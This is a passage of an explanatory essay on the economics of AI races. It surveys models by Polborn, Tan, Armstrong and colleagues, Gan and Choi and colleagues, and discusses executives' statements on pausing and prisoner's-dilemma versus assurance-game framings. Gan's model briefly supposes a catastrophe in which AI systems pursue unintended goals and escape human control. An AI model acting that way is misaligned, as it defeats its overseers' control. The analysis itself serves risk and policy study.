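With these figures, success is not worth having if the risk exceeds one in three. If the risk were 25 percent with two firms and 40 percent with six, the critical number of firms would lie between two and six.

Dropping out might still help, because a race with fewer firms is safer in this model. With an equal chance of winning, each of the six firms expects to lose $350 billion. If one firm left and the risk fell to 38 percent, that firm would expect to lose $380 billion, so it does better to stay. It would leave only if leaving cut the risk by more than five points. A firm can also stay in the race but slow down, and according to the Harris School article, if it convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too.

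Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number and more dangerous when it is above. Limiting every firm's computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with few competitors.

Polborn's 2025 model reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. Each firm in it decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe strikes everyone if any firm passes an unknown danger point. The risk depends only on the least restrained firm, so being more careful than that firm makes nobody safer and reduces a firm's own chance of winning. All the firms therefore end up equally reckless, at a level set by the firm that most wants to win.

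Let *N* be the number of firms, *v* the value of winning to the keenest firm as a fraction of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and α a measure of how decisive a small advantage is. If risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the lowest risk that the firms can sustain in equilibrium is

*P* = 1 ÷ [1 + (*N*² ÷ (*N* − 1)) · (1 + *v*/*N*) ÷ (α·*v*)].

The table gives the results when the gain from winning is only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. A firm whose restrictions are 5 percent looser than its only rival's has a 54 percent chance of winning when α is 3 and an 81 percent chance when α is 30.

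| Number of firms | Risk of catastrophe, α = 3 | Risk of catastrophe, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6% | 39% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

In the model, two firms that fear catastrophe ten times as much as they want the prize will accept a 42 percent risk of it if small advantages are decisive enough. Adding firms lowers the risk because slightly looser restrictions are less likely to put a firm ahead of nine rivals than ahead of one, while its loss from a catastrophe stays almost the same. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". A single developer would take no risk, partly because the only benefit of looser restrictions in the model is a better chance of winning. In reality, they might also make a system more capable and so bring medical cures sooner.

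The 2025 and 2026 models therefore differ on whether the world is safer with three developers or ten. In Gan's calibrated cases, total risk rises as labs join, which is consistent with the 2026 paper. A regulator considering a merger between developers would need to know whether danger depends mainly on the least careful firm or on how all of them divide their resources. Both models still imply that two rivals are more dangerous than a single firm.

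### When the shared loss cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents a more extreme model, in which the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy AGI. The two players are states, in effect the United States and China, but the reasoning would apply to firms if the winner took nearly everything.

Let *s* be the probability that the system is safe, *V* its value, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* what each side would lose in a catastrophe. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

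deploying first: *s*·*V* − (1 − *s*)·*D* − *I*

waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − *s*)·*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether or not the player deploys, so it doesn't affect the choice. The player deploys if *V* is greater than *I*/*s*. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *s*)·*D*)/*s*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though their expected payoff is negative.

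For example, let the system have an 80 percent chance of being safe and cost $20 billion to deploy, and let a catastrophe cost each side $1 trillion. The suicide region then runs from $25 billion to $275 billion. If the system is worth $100 billion, deploying it first means an expected loss of $140 billion and waiting means an expected loss of $200 billion, so each side tries to deploy first. If a catastrophe would cost each side $10 trillion instead, the bottom of the region stays at $25 billion and the top rises to $2,525 billion. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe does not deter the players and only widens the range in which they act against their own interests. (The paper's formula for the width of the region subtracts the larger value from the smaller, but the conclusion is right.)

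The cancellation depends on an assumption about what happens if a player waits. Tan takes it that the rival will certainly deploy, and with a system exactly as safe. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *q* and that otherwise nobody does. The player then deploys only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *q*)·(1 − *s*)·*D*) ÷ *s*.

The table shows how valuable the system must be, in billions of dollars, before a player deploys it.

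| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Catastrophe costs each side $1 trillion | Catastrophe costs each side $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 50 | 275 |
| 50% | 150 | 1,275 |
| 0% | 275 | 2,525 |

The size of the catastrophe matters again unless the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival has a 90 percent chance of deploying, making the catastrophe ten times as bad raises the required value from $50 billion to $275 billion. For a catastrophe as bad as extinction, even a 1 percent chance that the rival would hold back could make a player wait.

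In Tan's model, systems become safer with more research time, so a rival that deploys later should have a safer system. If the player's delay means that the rival deploys a system with an 85 percent chance of being safe instead of 80, the required value rises from $25 billion to $87.5 billion, even if the rival is certain to deploy. If a firm would survive the catastrophe, it can also learn by waiting. Choi and colleagues find that firms may delay too long to learn from their rivals' experiments.

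Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so each side should assume the other is accelerating. The paper contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts and can sustain restraint if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. But Fudenberg and Koh model firms that choose their speed throughout the race, and find that two level firms both pause if they are not too far beyond what is safe. Tan also accepts that if reliable monitoring showed a rival to be years from deployment, the leader would go back to weighing the full danger. The suicide region therefore describes players well only if they are sure, rather than merely worried, that someone else is about to deploy.

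A player might also think its rival is less careful. Suppose it gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and the rival's 70 percent. Even if its own system were worth nothing, deploying it first would mean an expected loss of $220 billion, against $300 billion if the rival deployed first. Tan calls this extra incentive to deploy first a "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so fear of a worse disaster gives the player more reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models. Two rivals can each believe the other is less careful, but at least one of them must be wrong.

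### When the most optimistic firm sets the pace

Developers can take too much risk even if they all weigh the harm to everyone. Suppose five such developers could each release the same kind of system. Releasing it would be good for the world if the risk of catastrophe were below 5 percent, but the true risk is 10 percent. Each developer estimates the risk independently and has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly putting it below 5 percent. The chance that at least one releases the system is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With ten developers, it is 65 percent.

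The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act for all, the most optimistic member decides, and that member's optimism is more likely than the others' to be mistaken. None of the five developers neglects the risk, since each would make the same choice if it had to bear all the harm itself.

If the five firms compared their test results, the firm with the low estimate could discover its error. Even without seeing the results, it could ask why four capable rivals had held back. But competitors have reasons to keep their results secret, and a firm may attribute a rival's delay to slow engineering rather than caution. Pooling estimates also helps less if the firms use similar methods and make the same mistakes.

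Barnett replies that the unilateralist's curse does damage only when the project is bad. When the project is good, it helps that a single optimist can go ahead. He adds that vetoes create the reverse problem. If five regulators could each block a beneficial system, and each had a one-in-ten chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block it 41 percent of the time.

In a real race, mistaken beliefs and competition can reinforce each other. Shulman points out that the least worried developer raises the level of risk that the others have to compete with. A more worried firm may then take risks it would refuse if it weighed all the consequences, because someone will win the prize anyway. Unlike the optimist, who has misjudged the risk, this firm is neglecting a risk it recognises.

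Leaders of the main developers have said publicly that the risk is serious. In 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* collects several later statements. In January 2023 Altman said the bad case was "lights out for all of us". The following month Musk called AI one of the biggest risks to civilisation. In October 2023 Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the world should take AI risks as seriously as climate change. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei also signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But Yann LeCun dismissed such fears while he was Meta's chief AI scientist.

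Of these statements, only Amodei's gives a number. His ten percent is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit, but the two are only loosely comparable, because Amodei was describing a wider range of disasters than the end of all life and estimating the danger from AI as a whole. The decision whether to speed up depends on how much danger one company adds. A leader who thinks rivals would go ahead anyway, or would be less careful, might put that figure close to zero or below.

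People who give a high estimate of the risk would not necessarily stop building AI if the competition disappeared. Shulman, who puts the chance of disaster above 10 percent, doesn't want a permanent ban on AI and thinks most AI companies wouldn't either, because they expect AI to do more good than harm. But he believes that most leaders who expect to build extremely powerful systems would take a year or two for safety testing if they had no competitors. If he is right, these leaders accept much of the risk because they think AI is worth it, and competition accounts for whatever risk the extra testing would have removed.

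## The advantage of being first

In the earlier example of three firms competing for a $500 billion prize, each firm sped up because the prize was large and speed raised its chance of winning. How much risk real developers will take therefore depends on how much a lead in AI is worth and how much of a lead a firm can gain by being less careful.

### Why a lead might pay

One possible advantage is data. People who use a chatbot correct its mistakes, rephrase their questions and show which answers they prefer. The developer can train the next version on this data, and a better version attracts more users, who supply more. Choi and colleagues note that this matters most for specialised tasks and rare requests, which a firm with few users hardly ever sees.

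A developer can also use its AI systems to build better ones. Google announced in 2024 that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that a firm with better internal models than its rivals will finish its next model sooner, and may extend its lead until it dominates the market. The advantage lasts only while the firm keeps its best models to itself, since rivals who could rent them would speed up too.

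Customers may also be reluctant to leave. An assistant that has learned a company's habits and works with its other software is hard to replace, because the company would have to set up a new one from scratch. Training costs keep rising too. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman wrote in 2023 that the amount of computation used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade. If costs grow faster than sales, the market can support fewer firms each year, and a firm that falls behind may be unable to pay for its next model.

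A lead may not last. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright argue that the data advantage is weaker when rivals can get similar data, or when a model soon stops improving with more data. Askell and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that latecomers can copy the leader's research. A customer who can change models by editing one line of code has little reason to stay with the firm that came first.

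These arguments describe how a lead could last or fade, but they don't establish how long a lead lasts. Choi and colleagues offer little direct evidence on this. They report that the valuations of leading private AI firms have tended to double about every six months, which suggests that investors expect large profits, but not that today's leader will earn them.

A firm can gain from rushing even if its lead is short, since three months ahead brings three months of extra sales. But a firm would presumably take a much smaller risk for one good quarter than for permanent control of the market. Models of AI races assume a value for the lead, and their results depend heavily on that value.

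### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model that several later ones extend. In the model, teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c*, which is how well it would do in the race if it took no precautions. Capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

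A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. That system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losing teams' safety levels do not affect these probabilities.

A team receives 1 if it builds a working system and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team builds a working system, it receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins when enmity is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

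The maximum, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions can make up for the whole difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams if μ is 1, but only a tenth of it if μ is 10.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning and there is no danger. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. It then has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster if it wins, which happens about half the time, so the overall risk of disaster rises by only about half a point. Because the gain is larger than the added risk, both teams cut their safety.

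As safety falls, winning becomes worth less, because the winner's system is more likely to fail. The teams stop at a safety level of 0.5, where another point of speed would gain each of them half a point and cost half a point. For *n* teams, the equilibrium is

*s* = μ ÷ (*e*·*n*),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

The teams end up with a 50 percent chance of disaster and the same even chance of winning that they started with. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model for competing firms, gives each firm's average payoff as

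*s* × [1/*n* + (1 − *e*)·(*n* − 1)/*n*].

In the example, this falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the two teams have halved the race's value to them without either gaining an advantage.

Full safety is always the joint optimum in this model, partly because nobody loses anything if the system arrives later. In reality, delay can hurt a patient waiting for a new drug or a firm paying interest on its data centres. The model can therefore show how a race leads teams to give up safety they all want, but not how much delay is worth accepting for more safety.

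### What rivals know about each other

The teams in the example knew nothing about anyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's.

A team that knows only its own capability chooses

*s* = *c* ÷ (*e*·*n* − *e* + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take more risk because they will seldom win otherwise. The strongest team still wins, so a disaster is likely only when even the strongest team is weak.

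When everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on how far ahead the leader is, a distance written Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team would have to lower its own safety level to *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth *s* − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)·*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e* before the second team gains anything by overtaking. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader wins with a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

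The table gives the overall chance of disaster when enmity is 1.

| Teams | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Extra knowledge often makes these teams more dangerous. As capabilities spread out, it quickly becomes unlikely that every team is weak, but two strong teams may still be close in capability. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra knowledge makes the teams safer only when both enmity and the importance of capability are low. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if all capabilities are public.

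More teams usually mean more danger, but again there is an exception. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because the strongest of five teams is rarely weak enough to take risks with safety.

The result about public knowledge is a problem for anyone who wants AI developers to be more open with each other. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) argue in a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the result depends on an extreme assumption. In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. In a real race, a slightly weaker firm may win because it has a better idea or better luck.

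Emery and colleagues therefore let a higher score raise the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. For two competitors with scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m*·(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If *m* is 6, a firm that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. The original model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

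In their main simulated example, capabilities range up to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below that. Firms take more risks when they learn they are close together and fewer when they learn they are far apart. The second effect is larger when leads are less decisive, because only firms that are nearly level have much to gain from taking risks. A firm that cannot see its rival's position keeps taking risks in case the race is close.

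Emery and colleagues suggest that a lead in AI would be more decisive if firms mainly apply more computing power to known methods, and less decisive if they need to find new ones. They also find that firms' ignorance of everyone's capability, including their own, remains at least as safe as the alternatives. This finding is of little use for policy, because a firm that has trained several generations of models knows something about its own capability.

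They change a second assumption by letting the loser's system cause harm. This makes races more dangerous because losers tend to be weaker firms that took more risks, and because each firm can rely on the other to provide some of the safety. If both firms' precautions count equally in the example with a 50 percent chance of disaster, a firm that cuts its own safety by one point lowers overall safety by only half a point. The equilibrium safety level then halves, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. This version is more realistic than one in which only the winner can do damage, because several developers release powerful models.

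### How much faster firms go

Gan tries to estimate how much each incentive adds to the speed of a race. The model covers a future period Gan calls takeoff, which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three firms each divide their computing power among serving customers, research into more capable AI, and safety research. In the model's catastrophe, AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and people lose control of them.

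Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn, which makes every later stage safer, but it also means the world spends longer with dangerous systems in use. In Gan's main case, the first effect is larger. If safety researchers learned nothing over time, delay would only add danger, and neither racing nor cooperating firms would slow down.

Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan defines the hurdle as the total hazard that one more month of delay must remove before a firm will accept the delay.

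If all three firms slow down together, the hurdle is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, meaning that the firms value profits 0.25 percent less for each month they wait. They lose nothing else by waiting, because none of them falls behind a rival.

A firm that slows down alone also loses some of its chance of winning the prize, which raises its total loss by 2.5 percent a month, to 2.75 percent. It counts only its own third of the danger it adds by going faster, so it accepts a month of delay only if the delay removes three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent. Gan divides this threshold into three parts.

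| Reason for refusing delay | Percent a month |
|---|---|
| Discounting of later profits | 0.25 |
| Danger to the other firms that the firm does not count | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | 7.50 |
| Total | 8.25 |

The hurdle determines how much computing power firms put into capability research, and so how fast and how dangerous takeoff is. The next table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both of the reasons that separate racing from cooperation. (The 37 months follows from the paper's formula for arrival dates.)

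| Situation | Hurdle, percent a month | Research share of computing power | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms race | 8.25 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Firms compete, but count all the danger they add | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

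The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent, if it is done first. But if the firms first start counting all the danger they add, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65 percent.

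The order matters because the two causes multiply each other's effects. A firm that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as large a reason to slow down, which also triples the effect of the contest, so it would be misleading to say that the contest causes 91 percent of the excess risk. Without either cause, the firms would slow down greatly.

The research share under the common rule is close to zero. Progress continues because computing power doubles every six months in the model. This growth also makes moderate restraint surprisingly ineffective. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of takeoff only from 18 months to 22. If the common rule could delay the end by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

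Safer technology also leads firms to go faster. If safety research were a quarter more productive and the firms kept their research share at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the firms would raise their research share to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

None of these figures was measured at a real company. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three firms from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50 percent research share and the prize, which makes up half of what the firms have at stake, are also assumptions. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing firms put exactly half their computing power into research.

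The 7.5 percent is therefore whatever the other two parts of the hurdle could not explain. If real firms hurried because their leaders thought the technology safe, or because they needed sales soon, this kind of calculation would count their haste as an effect of the contest. Gan accepts that the choice of target largely determines the result, but says the calculation does show that discounting and uncounted danger cannot by themselves explain such a fast race at such a high risk.

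Gan arrives at a contest that is only moderately fierce. If three firms are level, each wins the prize a third of the time. A one-year head start over two level rivals raises a firm's chance to 55 percent, while a one-month head start raises it only to 35 percent. Firms can race even when a month's lead does not decide the market, provided that the prize is large and each firm ignores most of the danger it adds.

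The result changes considerably when Gan repeats the calculation with a lower danger, a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Racing firms then require a month of delay to remove only 1.7 percent of the hazard, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 percent. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the reduction if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if Gan removes it second. The average is 44 percent, so the uncounted danger to other firms becomes the larger cause.

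If the risk from a takeoff at full speed is below about 12 percent, firms would put at least half their computing power into research even if speed did not improve their chance of winning the prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a figure of 5 to 10 percent, though the surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous. Competition is therefore not needed to explain the speed of developers who sincerely believe the risk is that low. At a risk of 10 percent, a month of delay would remove 0.63 percent of hazard at the racing speed. A single firm would refuse the delay because it requires a reduction of at least 0.75 percent, but the delay would be worthwhile under a common rule.

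Gan's calculation also fails if takeoff is very short. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 75 percent but takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, the risk per month is so high that hurrying through the period avoids more exposure, and no strength of contest makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium. If Gan instead keeps the contest as strong as in the main case, the firms put 95 percent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows.

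The 69 months is the joint optimum for the three firms, not the social optimum, and the calculation leaves out the income firms earn from customers along the way. The large difference between racing and the common rule is good evidence that, under these assumptions, the firms would be better off with a common limit, but it does not establish that six years of near-standstill would be best for everyone.

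### More firms, open research and restraint by one firm

Gan finds that each extra firm makes the others less willing to slow down, because there is one more rival to win the prize from and because each firm takes into account a smaller fraction of the danger it adds.

| Number of firms | Hurdle, percent a month | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
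| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures assume that adding firms does not change the total danger at a given speed. If each firm instead adds a fixed amount of danger, firms may slow down as more join. The total chance of catastrophe still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five firms, because there are more firms.

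Full publication slows development, the opposite effect to adding firms. If every firm immediately publishes all its findings about AI capability, they all build on the same knowledge, and a firm that does more research cannot get ahead because it helps its rivals as much as itself. Its research moves all the firms forward together, so the danger and the benefit to it rise in the same proportion, and it chooses the same speed as a common rule would set. In the model, the three firms take 69 months instead of 18, without any agreement on speed.

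Publication would achieve less in practice than in Gan's model. A firm that releases its findings six months late has a six-month head start, and one that keeps its best work private can still race. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read whatever the firms publish. The model covers the danger from AI systems that escape control, but not from criminals who use published research to do harm. Choi and colleagues make the related but more modest proposal of public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. These models give customers a cheaper alternative, which makes a private lead less valuable.

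Restraint by a single firm helps only a little. If one of the three cuts its research share to the 0.06 percent set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, because they are now more likely to win the prize and so have more to lose in a catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if all three followed it. If one firm instead cuts its share to 10 percent, the chance falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent under a rule requiring this of all three.

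Gan's firms choose a single research share for the whole of takeoff. They can't slow down in the last few months, when most of the danger occurs, or respond when a rival pulls ahead. A firm that could do either might find restraint more useful, or less safe, than these figures suggest.

### When competition makes firms wait

Choi and colleagues model a single firm that must choose between releasing a system at once and testing it first, and also two firms that each face this choice. If only one of the two releases early and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other enters. This share represents the advantage of being first.

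Suppose a safe system earns $100 million in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs $500 million in liability. Each system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, but the two firms' systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. A test lasting one period finds every fault. If both firms release at the same time, they split the profit or liability equally. Releasing immediately loses $20 million on average in the first period, so testing first maximizes the firms' combined expected profit. The table shows each firm's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars.

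| Later market share of a firm that releases first | Both test | Both release at once | Release while the rival tests | Test while the rival releases | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 30 | 28 | 32 | Both test |
| 70% | 40 | 30 | 36 | 24 | Whatever each expects of the other |
| 80% | 40 | 30 | 44 | 16 | Both release |

With a share of 80 percent, each firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does, and both end up $10 million worse off than if both had tested. With a share of 70 percent, each firm prefers to test unless it expects its rival to release early. Choi and colleagues attribute the rush in this case to fear of missing out. With a share of 60 percent, the lead is worth too little to justify the risk, so competition does no harm.

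A rush is more likely here because the systems are similar. If the two risks were unrelated, the chance that both systems were safe would fall from 80 to 64 percent. A firm would then be less likely to face a rival later, and a head start would be worth less. With an 80 percent share, each firm would again test if it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues think AI systems are becoming more alike because developers build them by similar methods and adapt many of them from a few large models.

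Competition can also make firms wait longer than is best for them jointly. Suppose now that the test finds only 85 percent of unsafe systems, and that a firm that releases first keeps 55 percent of the market. Release reveals for certain whether a system is safe, and because the two systems are alike, the firm that waits learns this about its own system for free. If one firm releases, it expects to earn $24 million, while the one that waits expects $36 million. If both test, each expects $26 million. So both test, although their combined expected earnings would be $60 million if one released and are only $52 million if neither does.

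A firm may also wait even when it would learn nothing from a rival. This can happen if the systems' risks are unrelated, being first brings no advantage, and a system is more likely than not to be unsafe. The rival will then probably fail, leaving the market to the firm that held back.

When a lead is worth little and firms can gain by letting a rival go first, competition therefore makes them more cautious than they would jointly choose to be. Choi and colleagues find that, when the liability for an unsafe system equals the profit from a safe one and the two periods count equally, firms go from rushing to waiting too long as the chance that a system is unsafe rises. Once that chance passes about 73 percent, firms test first whether they compete or not.

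This standard for waiting too long is based only on the firms' joint profits. Choi and colleagues show that having both firms test first is best for the public if an unsafe system would do enough damage to outsiders and the two periods count about equally. In that case, the reluctance that costs the firms $8 million in the example could benefit everyone else. If the possible harm is modest, the same reluctance could instead delay people's access to a useful system.

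As with a single firm, learning from a release is worth little if the developer can't withdraw the system before it does lasting damage. Developers also can't learn from a rival's failure if they can't see it, as when a fault stays hidden for years.

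## Whether firms would stop if their rivals stopped

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told a panel that he would probably advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined it. Transformer's newsletter report on the meeting, *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, quotes him as saying "I think so". In another session, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would need coordination. Amodei also wanted more time, but said he couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology about as fast, and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He added that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the only competition left would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them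 could work that out.

Reports of the session disagree about who made one remark. Transformer credits Amodei with saying "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The World Economic Forum's transcript, which comes from speech-recognition software and may contain errors, attributes the words to Hassabis. In the transcript, he is responding to a suggestion by the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, that everyone should hope for progress to take a little longer. The question about a pause came up in the other session, so the remark was not an answer to it. Both men wanted a slower pace, but neither offered to slow down first.

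### Two games that both end in a race

Transformer describes the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* describes the view it rejects using the following payoffs for one firm. Only the order of the numbers matters to the argument.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
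|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Firm races | 4 | 2 |

If its rival stops, the firm gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If its rival races, the firm gets 2 by racing and 0 by stopping. The firm therefore races in either case. Its rival does the same, so each gets 2, although both would have got 3 if they had stopped.

Swapping the two highest payoffs produces an assurance game, also called a stag hunt.

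| Assurance game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Firm races | 3 | 2 |

Two colleagues are in an assurance game if both would like to leave work at six but neither wants to be the only one to leave. Both leaving and both staying are equilibria, because neither colleague would want to change their choice alone. They may both stay, even though they would prefer to both leave, because each expects the other to stay.

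With these payoffs, a firm in the assurance game holds back if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. It needs good evidence about the rival, but no penalty for racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm races even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, so someone has to change the payoffs. A fine of 1.5 for racing would turn the first table into an assurance game in which the firm needs to be only half sure of its rival. A fine of more than 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

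An outsider who sees two firms racing can't tell which game they are in. Hassabis's answer doesn't settle it either, because firms in both games would rather all pause than all race. What a firm would do if its rivals had already stopped and it could continue without their knowing would be more revealing.

Even a direct answer to that question would be weak evidence, because a firm loses nothing by giving it. In both tables, a firm that intends to race still gains if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to promise restraint whether or not it means it. Such statements became common during 2026. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which quotes him, reports that AI executives and researchers were urging governments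 and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field. In July, according to Fortune (2026), staff from several AI companies had signed a statement that called for tools to pace development but did not yet ask any company to slow down.

### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

A philosophy teacher's forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argues that the race is an assurance game if the players think AI is dangerous enough. The post mainly discusses the United States and China, but the same reasoning applies to two firms.

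Let *W* be the value of winning the race with a system that stays under control, *D* the loss from a catastrophe, and *q* the chance that whoever builds the system causes one. If nobody builds it, nothing changes, and the payoff is 0. A firm that builds while its rival holds back can expect

(1 − *q*)·*W* − *q*·*D*.

This is negative when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), in which case a firm that knows its rival has stopped would rather stop too. If *q* is lower, the firm would rather build, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The same formula gives the one-in-three limit in the earlier example of six firms.

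The post responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who claims that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. Ash reasons that a country can keep nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building advanced AI and using it are the same act, so a side that holds back has no way to retaliate. The post replies that the threshold is 50 percent only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent.

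Ash also worries about how bad it would be to lose the race. In the post's model, how bad losing is doesn't affect which game the firms are playing, but it does affect how sure a firm must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. The table treats a catastrophe as nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Chance of catastrophe | Game | Confidence needed if losing is as bad as winning is good | Confidence needed if losing is three times as bad |
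|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | No confidence is enough | No confidence is enough |
| 12% | Assurance game | 81% | 90% |
| 20% | Assurance game | 44% | 62% |
| 50% | Assurance game | 11% | 20% |

Just above the dividing line, a firm must be almost certain that its rival will stop, so in practice the assurance game is little easier to escape than the prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the post also quotes, thinks any agreement would be unstable because a country could too easily break out of it and would fear that others might. The post accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part, but says an agreement needs no punishments once each side is sure the other will comply.

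One commenter points out that winning quickly could determine whether a particular leader dies of old age or lives for a very long time, which makes *W* larger and raises the dividing line. The line also depends on what the firm itself would lose. If a wave of fraud would cost a developer $5 billion and the prize is $500 billion, the line is at 99 percent. The race is therefore almost always a prisoner's dilemma for harms that the firm would survive.

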